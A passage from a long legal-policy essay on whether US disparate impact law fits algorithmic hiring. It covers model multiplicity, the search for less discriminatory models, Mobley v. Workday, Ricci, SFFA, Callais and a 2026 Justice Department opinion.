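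This could happen with the employer that trained a model on address alone. Address predicted ratings only because supervisors rated group A higher and most of group A lived in the north. The correlation is just 0.12, but with 1,000 past workers in each half of the city, the gap between 56% with good ratings in the north and 44% in the south is more than five standard errors. An expert could therefore truthfully testify that address predicts ratings. If the supervisors were prejudiced, the employer would be defending its model with a correlation that their prejudice produced.

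Barocas and Selbst saw no easy fix. There is often no obvious way to remove the effects of past discrimination from historical data, and changing a model's results afterwards is legally and politically contentious. They thought a solution would require reexamining what "discrimination" and "fairness" mean.

Pauline Kim's *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) made a broader complaint. Yunsieg Kim and Eisler quote the article as calling disparate impact doctrine "a poor fit" for algorithmic employment decisions, because the elements of the statute do not fit data-driven systems neatly. This view is understandable. The plaintiff has to identify a particular employment practice, but a model may blend hundreds of inputs. The employer then has to show that the practice relates to the job, a standard that courts developed for exams and physical tests that somebody chose for a reason. Finally,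 the plaintiff has to propose an alternative to a model that only the employer or its vendor has seen.

### Why a correlation may not be enough

Selmi (2021), in *Algorithms, Discrimination and the Law*, replies that the critics have underestimated the case law. Identifying the practice should be simple, because Title VII lets the plaintiff treat a whole decision process as one practice if its parts are "not capable of separation for analysis". An inscrutable model fits that description very well.

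The main disagreement is over business necessity. Selmi argues that courts have not accepted a statistically significant correlation as sufficient on its own. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected an employer's evidence for its tests even though several of the correlations were significant. The Court objected in part that supervisors had rated workers against a vague standard, which helps anyone challenging a model trained on ratings. Most employment tests correlate with performance at around 0.3, where 1.0 is perfect. Courts also ask whether the test can distinguish the people it selects from those it rejects, especially if the employer ranks applicants by score.

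That question will be hard to answer for many models because their training data cover only people who were hired. Selmi compares this to a law school that finds a correlation between admission test scores and first-year grades. If the school has never admitted anyone with a low score, it doesn't know how such students would have done.

Selmi also relies on a case in which Philadelphia's transit authority required applicants for its police force to run a mile and a half in twelve minutes, a test that disproportionately excluded women. The authority argued that faster was always better. In 1999 a federal appeals court rejected that argument and told the authority to show that the cutoff measured the minimum qualifications for the job. The authority later did so and won, so a demanding legal standard for employers does not guarantee that plaintiffs win.

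An employer with an inscrutable model would be in a worse position than the transit authority. According to Selmi, the employer could say only that it knows the model works, because the model was built to work, but doesn't know why. Selmi calls this the "trust us" defense and finds no precedent for accepting it. The employer bears the burden of proof at this stage. Selmi argues that accepting the defense would also make the final stage pointless, because nobody can propose an alternative to an inscrutable model.

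That last point seems too strong. A plaintiff who has the data can train a rival model and compare the results without understanding how either model works, as Selmi partly acknowledges. The rest of the reply is persuasive for models that nobody can explain, but less so for models with a plausible explanation. Selmi concedes that an employer has probably met its burden if the model correlates with a valid measure of performance and the employer can say what distinguishes the people selected. For example, a model that rejects applicants with long commutes because commute length predicts early resignation might pass, even if it mostly excludes applicants from one neighborhood. So Barocas and Selbst's worry still applies when the correlation makes sense and a court accepts a tainted performance measure as valid. In 2021 Selmi knew of no decided case on an inscrutable algorithm, so the whole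 argument was a prediction based on older kinds of tests.

### An advantage in proof

Kim and Eisler go further than Selmi and claim that disparate impact law suits algorithms better than it suits people. They give three reasons, which they call consistency, replicability and flatness.

A consistent model applies the same criteria with the same weights to everyone, which makes the statistics cleaner than those for a tired manager, who may judge two identical résumés differently. Language models add some randomness, but Kim and Eisler argue that the models' overall patterns stay stable. They cite work by Jiafu An and colleagues, who had well-known language models evaluate about 361,000 résumés and found consistent racial and gender disparities.

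Replicability means that an expert can run the model again, change an input and measure the difference. Kim and Eisler contrast this with *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), where the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together. Wal-Mart had left decisions to thousands of local managers, and the Court did not regard that discretion as a common practice. An algorithm, however, is a specified process that the plaintiff can identify.

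They call a model flat because it is one fixed process, without the mixture of motives, moods and office culture that affects a manager's decision. Even a model with billions of parameters is flat in this sense. A plaintiff can make an opening case even if the model is opaque, since anyone with access can run it on a set of applicants and compare the results by race. The employer then has to explain why those results are necessary.

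Kim and Eisler's "algorithmic advantage" is an advantage in proving discrimination, not a disparate benefit. A model that rejects Black applicants at twice the white rate has this advantage in full, but Black applicants gain nothing from it until someone sues successfully.

Few people have sued over algorithms with unequal effects, and Kim and Eisler blame a shortage of information. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm screened them, and those who suspect it see only their own rejections. One of the cases they cite, the EEOC's suit against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, ended in a $365,000 settlement in 2023. But the EEOC accused the company of using software that automatically rejected people by age, which is disparate treatment and easy to recognize once someone finds it. The suit therefore gives little indication of how courts will handle a neutral model with unequal effects.

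They propose three ways to get more information:

- Testers could submit fictitious applications, as civil rights groups have long done with landlords.
- Employers, lenders and landlords could report the outcomes of algorithmic decisions by protected group, much as large employers already report the makeup of their workforce.
- Regulators could have a right to see aggregate results, without access to source code.

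Outcome reports would probably help disparate impact plaintiffs most. A tester who sends two résumés that differ only in the name will see no difference in how the model treats them if it ignores names, even if it rejects most real Black applicants because of where they live. Audit rights depend on regulators who want to use them. Kim and Eisler note that the Trump administration indicated in June 2026 that it would no longer pursue disparate impact claims.

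Their description also fits a model better than it fits a hiring process. Vendors update their models, customers adjust the settings, and recruiters decide how much attention to give a score, so whether the process is still a single practice is a factual question.

### Equally accurate models with unequal effects

The best reason to think that algorithms have made the doctrine more useful is what computer scientists call model multiplicity, the fact that many different models can predict the same outcome about equally well. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) illustrates this with two models that are each correct for 80% of people but make different individual predictions, and so produce different disparities.

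This can happen because accuracy depends on how many mistakes a model makes, regardless of who suffers them. If two models each make 200 mistakes in yes-or-no predictions about the same 1,000 people, and none of their mistakes overlap, they disagree about 400 people. Choosing one model over the other can therefore change the outcome for many people without changing the overall accuracy.

Suppose a delivery company tests three models on 1,000 past workers, 500 from group A and 500 from group B (the figures are invented). In group A, 300 workers were good at the job, and in group B, 250 were. Each model selects 550 people. The company currently uses the first model in the table. It made the retrained model by running the same training procedure from a different random starting point, and the trimmed model by dropping several inputs that correlate with group membership.

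| Model | Accuracy | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio | Good workers selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80% | 330 (66%) | 220 (44%) | 0.67 | 450 |
| Retrained | 80% | 295 (59%) | 255 (51%) | 0.86 | 450 |
| Trimmed | 77% | 275 (55%) | 275 (55%) | 1.00 | 435 |

The current model rejects 30 good workers from group A and 70 from group B. The retrained model rejects 50 from each group. Each model also selects 100 people who were bad at the job.

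In a lawsuit, rejected applicants from group B would first cite the ratio of 0.67. If the company then proves that its model predicts performance well enough to count as a business necessity, the applicants can respond with the retrained model, which finds just as many good workers with a much smaller disparity. Title VII makes the company liable if it refuses to adopt such an alternative. Selmi notes that the company can avoid liability by adopting it.

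The trimmed model is harder to judge because it removes the disparity but selects 15 fewer good workers, a loss of about 3%. The applicants would argue that the model still serves the company's needs, and the company would disagree. The statute has no rule for how many good workers a company must give up to reduce a disparity.

Before algorithms, plaintiffs had fewer options at this stage. In some cases they proposed grouping test scores into bands instead of hiring in strict order of score, but Selmi describes the case law as underdeveloped. Multiplicity gives plaintiffs a concrete product to offer, and it has brought some of the critics closer to the doctrine's defenders. Barocas and Pauline Kim are both among the coauthors of Black and colleagues' *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, which would build on this stage by adding a duty to search. (Whether choosing a model for its smaller racial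 disparity is itself a use of race is a separate dispute.)

### Where a disparate benefit can enter

The retrained model mostly redistributes opportunities. Group B gains 35 places and group A loses 35, while the company does no better than before. However, a gain from better prediction can be raised in a lawsuit in the same way if the practice it would replace has a disparate impact.

In the example of the landlord who demanded an extra month's rent from everyone, waiving the payment for applicants whom a trait-blind model scored as safe raised the ratio of Black to white move-in rates from 0.67 to 0.89. Applicants who could not afford the payment could challenge the blanket rule under the Fair Housing Act and offer the model as the less discriminatory alternative. They would have to show that the model protected the landlord against missed rent about as well as the rule did. If they succeeded,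 the disparate benefit would count in their favor because it would show that an available alternative produced a smaller disparity.

Now suppose the extra month's rent had kept out 25 out of 100 applicants in each group. A model might still let in 20 more Black applicants and 5 more white ones, which would be a large disparate benefit. But nobody could sue the landlord for keeping the rule, because it excluded both groups at the same rate. Disparate impact law does not create a general duty to improve on a fair practice, however much a disadvantaged group would gain.

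The existing doctrine therefore covers part of what a legal category for disparate benefit would cover. It can require a better model to replace an unequal practice, but not merely because the model would do good. People who want the law to go that far need something like Lobel's duty to automate, which has its own problems.

### How much searching is enough

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* acknowledges that finding the least discriminatory of all equally effective models is difficult, since a firm can't test every possible model. But it argues that a firm can almost certainly, in practice and with some effort, find an equally effective model that is less discriminatory than its first attempt, because the firm would have to be very lucky for its first model to have the smallest disparity.

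The improvement may not be large, and the room for it shrinks as models become more accurate. Two models that are 95% accurate can disagree about at most 100 people in 1,000, compared with 400 at 80% accuracy. When the groups differ in the outcome itself, all very accurate models will reproduce most of that difference.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes civil society groups urging firms to search for less discriminatory alternatives during development, and federal and state regulators telling them to do so, though federal credit rules have since dropped the effects test. These instructions leave it unclear when a firm may stop searching. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats this as an optimal stopping problem, in which the developer must decide after each attempt whether another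 is worthwhile. The developer retrains a model with different random starting points and observes how much the disparity varies. The paper's algorithm then calculates an upper bound, correct with high probability, on how much more the disparity could fall with further retraining. If the bound is small, the developer can show it to a court as evidence of a good-faith search.

A simpler calculation shows why a finite search can support such a claim. If each retraining is an independent draw from the same pool of possible models, the chance that 299 draws all miss the best 1% of the pool is:

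$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$$

After 299 attempts, the developer can be 95% confident of having found at least one model in the best 1%. But the developer can't tell from this how much better the remaining models might be, which is the question Hays and colleagues address.

The guarantee covers only what retraining can achieve. It doesn't show what would happen if the company predicted a different outcome or collected better information about applicants, and those choices may matter much more than the random starting point. A company that trains its model on biased ratings could truthfully certify that hundreds of retrained versions are no better, since all of them learned from the same ratings. A plaintiff would still need to question design choices such as the use of those ratings.

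Chance can also make a model look better in testing than it is. With 500 people in each group, the measured gap in selection rates has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. When a firm picks the best-looking of several hundred models, part of that model's lead may be due to chance, so a careful firm would test the model again on people it had not used to make the choice. A careful plaintiff's expert who has tried several hundred models and brings one to court would do the same.

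### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most prominent court test of these ideas concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and has gotten none. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m.

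In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because knowing about a tool's unequal effects is not the same as intending them. She let his disparate impact claims over race, age and disability continue. Workday had argued that a software vendor is not an employer. Lin answered that the law also covers an employer's agents, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated the screening and rejection of applicants to its tools.

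At this stage Mobley needed only plausible allegations. Lin relied on his unbroken run of rejections across many industries, their timing, and the claim that Workday had trained its tools on biased data. The run of rejections is weaker evidence than it looks. The plaintiffs' figures for 2024, given in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), are more than 356 million applications through Workday and more than 27 million job offers, or roughly 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application independently had that chance, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offers. If the chance were 3%, as it might be for someone in a crowded field, about one in 21 would get none. Neither figure can establish that one group does worse than another, because that requires data on many applicants and their traits.

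In May 2025 the court let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California described Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy". But the judge wrote only that Mobley had "substantially alleged" such a policy, applied a standard close to plausibility, and left Workday free to prove later that its system does not work in a unified way. Kim and Eisler therefore read too much into the order when they cite it as confirmation that an algorithm is the identifiable practice missing in *Wal-Mart*. Under the order, Workday is also no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet if its software only applies criteria that the employer chose.

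Later events support Kim and Eisler's point about information, though a right to evidence does little for plaintiffs whose lawyers lack the time or money to pursue it. In January 2026 the plaintiffs said they were still waiting for documents and data from Workday's bias audits. The US District Court for the Northern District of California put much of the blame on the plaintiffs' own lawyers in its *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026). The lawyers had received Workday's customer list in October 2025 but had not subpoenaed any third parties. They had also asked the court to compel production of customer data and bias testing, but never filed the further briefing it requested.

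The plaintiffs nevertheless won most of the legal arguments in 2026. HR Dive reported that Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in June Lin allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. The same order dismissed one plaintiff's new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, which the court had not given her permission to add. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* case page records that in July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately.

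On September 14 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify classes, which would let a few named people sue on behalf of everyone affected. On November 10 Workday opposed the request and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday says the case involves three features built by two companies on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. The court has not ruled on either request and has set a hearing for March 9, 2027.

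If Workday is right about its features, the algorithm is less of a single practice than Kim and Eisler assume. The missing ages are a more basic obstacle, because nobody can measure an age disparity without knowing or estimating ages. The 2025 order suggested using graduation years as a substitute.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from the nearly 500 that had not. Those accounts are weak evidence about the features' effect, because most applications fail with or without them. A better test would compare the gap in success rates between older and younger applicants at the two sets of employers. If the gap were no wider where the features were on, the plaintiffs would have trouble blaming the software for it.

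No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools have a disparate impact, so none has considered business necessity or less discriminatory alternatives in the case. The age claim may never raise the question of alternatives, because under *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) an employer accused of an unequal effect on older workers has to show only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if another method would have served it equally well with a smaller disparity. A test of the search for a less discriminatory model would have to come from the race and sex claims.

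## The view that using race to help a group is itself discrimination

If a company replaces its hiring model with an equally accurate one because the new model has a smaller racial disparity, it has acted on race, even if neither model uses race as an input. Some judges and scholars consider this discrimination, and since 2025 the federal executive branch has largely agreed. Their principle is called color-blindness, after Justice John Marshall Harlan's dissent in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the decision that upheld segregated railway cars. It is a strict form of anticlassification that rules out most trait-aware models but allows many disparate benefits.

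### Individuals, motives and quotas

Supporters of color-blindness hold that the right to equal treatment belongs to individuals. The Fourteenth Amendment protects "any person" and Title VII "any individual". If a firm gives a good client to a woman instead of a man because of their sex, the fact that men still do well on average does not make up for his loss. He may never have had the average man's advantages.

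Supporters also argue that a helpful motive does not change what the employer did. In *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* (1995), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that racial discrimination based on "benign prejudice" is "just as noxious" as the malicious kind. Supporters distrust claims of good motives because people who sort others by race usually believe they have a good reason, and judges may not be able to tell who is right. They also want the same rule applied to everyone. An employer may not mark women down for leaving sooner on average, even if the average is accurate, so it is hard to see why accuracy should justify a model that scores a man below a woman with the same rating.

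This is a serious problem for the trait-aware model in the sales example. Its defenders can answer that the managers used sex first, by giving every woman the lowest rating, and that the model only undoes the effect. A supporter of color-blindness would tell the firm to fix the ratings or drop them. Dropping them would reduce the firm's expected sales from 11,000 to 10,000, a loss that supporters of color-blindness think the law already requires employers to accept.

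Their last argument is that the threat of disparate impact lawsuits pushes employers toward quotas. Suppose the warehouse whose test passed 60 of 100 white applicants and 42 of 100 Black applicants hires everyone who passes, 102 people in all. The ratio of the Black hiring rate to the white rate is 0.70, low enough to put the warehouse at risk of a lawsuit. It could pay for a study to show that the test predicts performance, or it could hire 56 white and 46 Black applicants, which raises the ratio to 0.82. The second option is cheap, but four white applicants who would have been hired are turned away because of their race.

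Employers do have an incentive to hire by quota to avoid discrimination lawsuits, but it is unclear how often they do so. Few discrimination plaintiffs win, which weakens the threat, and an employer that quietly uses quotas risks being sued for using them. New Haven, Connecticut, was sued over steps it took to avoid a discrimination lawsuit.

### *Ricci* and the discarded examinations

In 2003 New Haven gave examinations to 118 firefighters who wanted to become lieutenants or captains. A consulting firm had written the tests for the city after interviewing and observing people who held those jobs. The results were as follows:

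| Examination | White candidates passing | Black candidates passing | Hispanic candidates passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

City rules limited each promotion to the top three scorers, so no Black candidate could fill any of the vacancies then open. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others threatened to sue if it didn't. The city's civil service board split evenly after several hearings, so the results did not count. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, seventeen white and one Hispanic, then sued for disparate treatment.

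In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for firefighters who had sued New Haven for discarding the results of a promotion exam. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the city had rejected the results because the highest scorers were white, and that this decision was based on race even though the city wanted to avoid disparate impact liability. An employer may discard results for that reason only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would otherwise be liable.

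A large disparity in pass rates does not meet that standard by itself. The Black pass rate on the lieutenant examination was 0.54 of the white rate, far below four-fifths, but New Haven also needed strong evidence that the tests were unrelated to the job, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller disparity. The majority found no strong evidence of either. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, would have required only good cause to doubt that the tests could survive a challenge.

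The ruling therefore did not end race-conscious compliance with disparate impact law, but it made such compliance risky. Kennedy also wrote that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. The argument for designing models with race in mind depends largely on whether developers can rely on that passage.

Justice Antonin Scalia joined the majority but thought it had only postponed the "evil day" when the Court must decide whether disparate impact law is constitutional. He reasoned that if the federal government may not discriminate by race, it may not pass a law that makes employers do so, and that disparate impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales" by making employers base decisions on racial outcomes. He said the law might be saved by treating unequal effects as an evidentiary tool to "smoke out" intentional discrimination.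 But he doubted that the statute's text fits that reading, because an employer cannot escape liability by showing good faith.

### The ban on adjusting scores

Congress had already outlawed one method of balancing results, which critics called race norming. Until the early 1990s the U.S. Employment Service, which referred job seekers to employers through state offices, reported scores on its aptitude test as percentiles within racial groups. A Black applicant and a white applicant who each scored higher than 70% of their own group looked equal to an employer, even if their raw scores were far apart.

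The Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also wrote disparate impact into Title VII, ended the practice of adjusting test scores by race. When employers select people for jobs or promotions, they may not "adjust the scores of, use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter" the results of employment-related tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban has no exception for adjustments meant to help a group or to improve a test's predictions. Kennedy relied on it in *Ricci*. He argued that if an employer may not rescore a test by race, it may not take the greater step of discarding the test to get a better racial mix, unless it has a strong basis in evidence that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact.

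The ban is the clearest obstacle to group-specific cutoffs in hiring. A court would first have to decide that a model's score is an employment-related test, but a model that ranks applicants by expected performance serves the same purpose as one. It is less clear whether the ban covers a model that uses race as an input at prediction time. The employer could argue that it adjusted no scores, because the model produced only one for each applicant. A rejected applicant could reply that changing the race entered for him would change his score. Even if the employer won that point, it would still face an ordinary disparate treatment claim.

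The ban does not cover lending or housing, and it probably doesn't cover how a firm assigns clients to its existing employees. Because it applies to the results of a test, it doesn't clearly cover an employer that chooses among tests before using any of them.

### *SFFA*, *Ames* and *Callais*

Three recent Supreme Court decisions have strengthened the legal case for color-blindness. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), or *SFFA*, the Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina could not consider race in admissions. It applied strict scrutiny, which requires a government to show that a racial classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Harvard is private but takes federal money, so the Court held it to the same standard. The universities said they wanted to train future leaders and expose students to different outlooks. Chief Justice John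 Roberts wrote that no court could measure whether they had met these goals or tell when they should stop considering race.

A company with a trait-aware model could answer this part of *SFFA* better than Harvard did, because it can measure how much accuracy it gains from race and stop when the gain disappears. Two of Roberts's other objections would remain. He called admissions "zero-sum", so a plus for some applicants is a minus for others, and he noted a lower court's finding that Harvard's use of race had reduced the number of Asian Americans it admitted by 11.1%. He also objected to assuming that people of one race think alike. Using race in a model doesn't require that assumption, but it does mean treating race as information about an individual, and a judge who thinks the law should be color-blind would probably object to that too.

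In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman sued after losing a promotion to a lesbian colleague and then her own post to a gay man. Because she belonged to a majority group, the lower courts required extra evidence that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement because Title VII gives the "same protections" to every individual. A white applicant who challenges a race-aware model therefore faces the same burden of proof as a Black applicant. The Court did not decide whether any use of race to help a minority is lawful.

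*Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) changed the law on unequal effects in voting. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) describes how Louisiana drew one majority-Black district out of six, then added a second after voters sued under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. Voters who described themselves as "non-Black" sued over the new map, and the Supreme Court ruled for them on April 29. Section 2 prohibits some voting rules because of their results, but the Court held that a state violates it only when the evidence supports a "strong inference" of intentional discrimination. Section 2 therefore had not required the second district and could not justify Louisiana's use of race in drawing it. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that the majority had left Section 2 without legal effect.

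The Court also described evidence that could support such an inference. If a state's redistricting software produces many maps that meet all the state's goals, and the state rejects the ones with majority-minority districts without a valid reason, a court could infer that race was the reason. This resembles the argument from model multiplicity in disparate impact cases. But as the Congressional Research Service explains, the challengers' own map may not use race as a criterion. If courts applied that condition to hiring, a plaintiff could not offer a model trained with a penalty on the racial gap. A model retrained from a different random starting point might qualify, although someone would have to compare results by race to notice that its gap was smaller.

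### The Justice Department's 2026 opinion

In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, the chair of the EEOC, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions are constitutional as the EEOC interprets them. On June 9 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they are not.

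Proponents of this view start from *Davis* and *Feeney*, under which the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. They argue that disparate impact liability pushes employers to look at racial results and change their decisions because of them, as New Haven did, and that this pressure is constant because nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another. In their view, the government may not use private employers to achieve what it could not do itself. They conclude that unless courts narrow the doctrine sharply, the law compels the racial discrimination that the Constitution forbids.

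The Office of Legal Counsel reads Congress's provisions narrowly rather than concluding that they must be struck down. It relies on the rule that lawyers should choose a reasonable reading of a statute that avoids serious constitutional doubts, and it models its reading on *Callais*. Under this reading, unequal effects matter only as evidence, and a practice is unlawful only if there is a significant likelihood that the employer intended to discriminate. Scalia mentioned this possible reading in *Ricci*, but the Office doesn't repeat his doubts about whether it fits the text.

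The Office then sets three limits on liability and treats all of them as essential. Under the first, business necessity, an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and the Office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements are job-related. Almost any model that predicts performance would meet this standard. Even the employer that trained a model on address alone might meet it by saying that people who live nearby are more punctual. Barocas and Selbst feared in 2016 that courts would accept a bare correlation, but under the Office's standard an employer might not have to show even a correlation.

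Another limit is that plaintiffs must show, from the complaint onward, that the specific practice, not outside factors or the employer's other practices, caused the disparity. This may be easy if one model rejects applicants automatically, but it is much harder if several features and a recruiter all contribute to the decision, as Workday says they do.

Finally, plaintiffs must prove that an alternative practice would have less disparate impact and work equally well, taking cost into account. If its effectiveness is reasonably debatable, they lose. In the delivery company example, the trimmed model would not qualify because it selects fewer good workers than the current one. The retrained model selects just as many with a much smaller disparity, so it is the kind of alternative the Office of Legal Counsel has in mind.

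But even that comparison is debatable. Suppose the current and retrained models disagree about 100 of the 1,000 workers in the test, and each is right about half of them. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then:

$$\frac{\sqrt{100}}{1000} = 0.01$$

At the usual 95% confidence level, the test can't rule out that the retrained model is almost two percentage points less accurate. The company could raise this objection to almost any rival model unless the test was enormous. A court would have to decide how small the possible loss must be for the models to count as equally accurate, and the Office gives no figure.

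The Office of Legal Counsel also condemns two sets of EEOC rules. Since 1978, the Uniform Guidelines have described how employers should validate tests. They list 34 items of essential documentation for a study of whether a test predicts job performance, which the Office considers far more than Title VII requires. The Office also rejects the 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, which allowed employers to respond to an actual or likely disparity with goals and timetables based on race or sex.

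### Three models under the opinion

The boldest claim in the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion is that an action taken to alter racial balance is intentional discrimination against the people who are "balanced down", even if the action is neutral and classifies nobody by race. The Office's support for this claim is weaker than for the rest of its argument. It cites a sentence from *Callais* about race playing a role in a government decision. It also cites Justice Samuel Alito's dissent, which has no legal force, from the Court's refusal to hear *Coalition for TJ*, a challenge to a Virginia high school's admissions policy.

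The claim makes little difference to a trait-aware model that uses race at prediction time, since such a model already classifies people by race openly. An employer could not defend the model by proving that race makes its predictions more accurate, because Title VII does not allow business necessity as a defense to intentional discrimination. The employer also could not defend it by saying that it values diversity, which the Office of Legal Counsel rejects as a business goal in this setting. Title VII has a narrow exception for jobs that require one sex, but none for race.

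Whether a company may lawfully choose a trait-blind model because it narrows a gap depends on this claim. When the delivery company moves to its retrained model, 35 places pass from group A to group B, although neither model uses race. On this view, if the company switched because its engineers wanted more people from group B, the group A applicants who lost places lost them to racial balancing and could sue, but the same switch would be lawful if the company made it because the retrained model was cheaper to run. A court would have to read the engineers' messages to tell the two cases apart.

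This would threaten much of the work that computer scientists do to make models fairer. Penalizing a model during training for the gap between groups, or searching several hundred retrained models for the smallest disparity, has no purpose except to change the balance between groups. Under the opinion, the plaintiffs' best evidence against the company would be its own efforts to make the model fairer.

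An accuracy gain that nobody sought for racial reasons is different. Suppose an employer drops a degree requirement and adopts a trait-blind model because the model finds better workers, and Black applicants gain most. The employer has not classified anyone by race or tried to change the racial balance of its workforce. Nothing in the opinion makes this unlawful. The Office of Legal Counsel says white applicants can bring disparate impact claims too, but they would need to show a disparity against white applicants, and narrowing an existing gap does not create one.

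The same reasoning would protect the landlord who waived the extra month's rent, although the opinion covers only employment. So disparate benefit in its original sense, as a by-product of better prediction, is acceptable under the color-blind view. People who hold that view might welcome it, because it rewards individuals for being good workers or tenants when a crude rule had misjudged them. But promoting the model by pointing to its benefit for Black applicants creates a difficulty. An employer that lists this benefit among its reasons for buying the model has given a plaintiff evidence of a racial purpose, even if it would have bought the model anyway.

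### Comparing results by race

The limit on alternatives is hard to reconcile with the claim about neutral measures. A plaintiff must offer a practice with less disparate impact, which requires comparing results by race. If the employer refuses an equally good alternative, the Office of Legal Counsel treats the refusal as a sign that the employer wanted the disparity. But an employer that accepts the alternative to reduce the disparity has acted to alter racial balance.

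The Office might answer that a plaintiff's comparison is only evidence, like the statistics in any lawsuit over intentional discrimination, and its opinion explicitly allows statistics for that purpose. An employer that accepts a better alternative to avoid losing a lawsuit might also have the strong basis in evidence that *Ricci* requires. But as the Office emphasizes, the Supreme Court left open in *Ricci* whether that standard would satisfy the Constitution. An employer that wants to check its model before anyone sues has even less protection, because it may not yet know whether it would lose.

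In a footnote, the Office of Legal Counsel complains that employers often cannot know whether a practice has an adverse impact until they study it, so the EEOC's guidelines bring race into the evaluation of nearly every practice. The factual point is correct, and it applies equally to a careful employer that audits a model to find out whether it discriminates. The Office does not forbid such an audit, but what the employer does afterwards may be unlawful. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the opinion could make it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing their hiring tools for unintentional bias.

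A cautious employer may find it safest to stop checking its algorithms for racial disparities. That would also deprive plaintiffs of the records they need to prove intentional discrimination, which the Office says it wants to expose.

### Objections to the opinion

The opinion binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling (National Law Review, *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact*, 2026). It also does not change Title VII (Zheliabovskii, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, 2026). Workers can still bring disparate impact claims, and judges must still follow the statute and the Supreme Court's precedents. The opinion does not address age discrimination, so it does not affect the age claim in *Mobley v. Workday*.

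Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson, law professors at Washington University in St. Louis and Columbia, have published a direct reply. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they argue that the opinion mischaracterizes how the standard of proof works and misreads the text and purpose of Title VII.

Critics of the Office of Legal Counsel's reading have considerable support in the text of the 1991 Act. Under the Act, a plaintiff who has shown a disparity wins if the employer fails to prove business necessity *or* refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. The Office makes an equally effective alternative a condition of any liability, which changes the "or" to an "and". It also presumes that common requirements are job-related, although Congress put the burden of proving this on the employer. One of its examples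 is the high school graduation requirement, which the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*.

A similar dispute concerns how good an alternative must be. The Office's standard, including the attention to cost, comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). In the 1991 Act, Congress told courts to apply the law of alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before that decision. The Office can reply that the Court took the standard from an opinion in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988). But only four justices joined that part of *Watson*, so it was not clearly the law on June 4 either.

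*Griggs* is a further obstacle. The Office of Legal Counsel sees at least a serious risk that Duke Power intended to discriminate, but the Court assumed the company had no such intent and still ruled against it.

How far *Callais* applies outside voting is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Court was interpreting a law that enforces the Fifteenth Amendment. Such a law must be proportionate to the right it enforces, and that amendment prohibits only intentional discrimination. Congress's power to regulate private employers rests mainly on the commerce clause, which contains no such limit. The Office can answer that equal protection restricts everything the federal government does, whichever power it uses. That argument depends on whether disparate impact law compels employers to discriminate, which *Callais* doesn't settle. *Ricci* offers some evidence on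 each side, because New Haven felt pressure to discriminate but the Court held that Title VII forbade it to do so.

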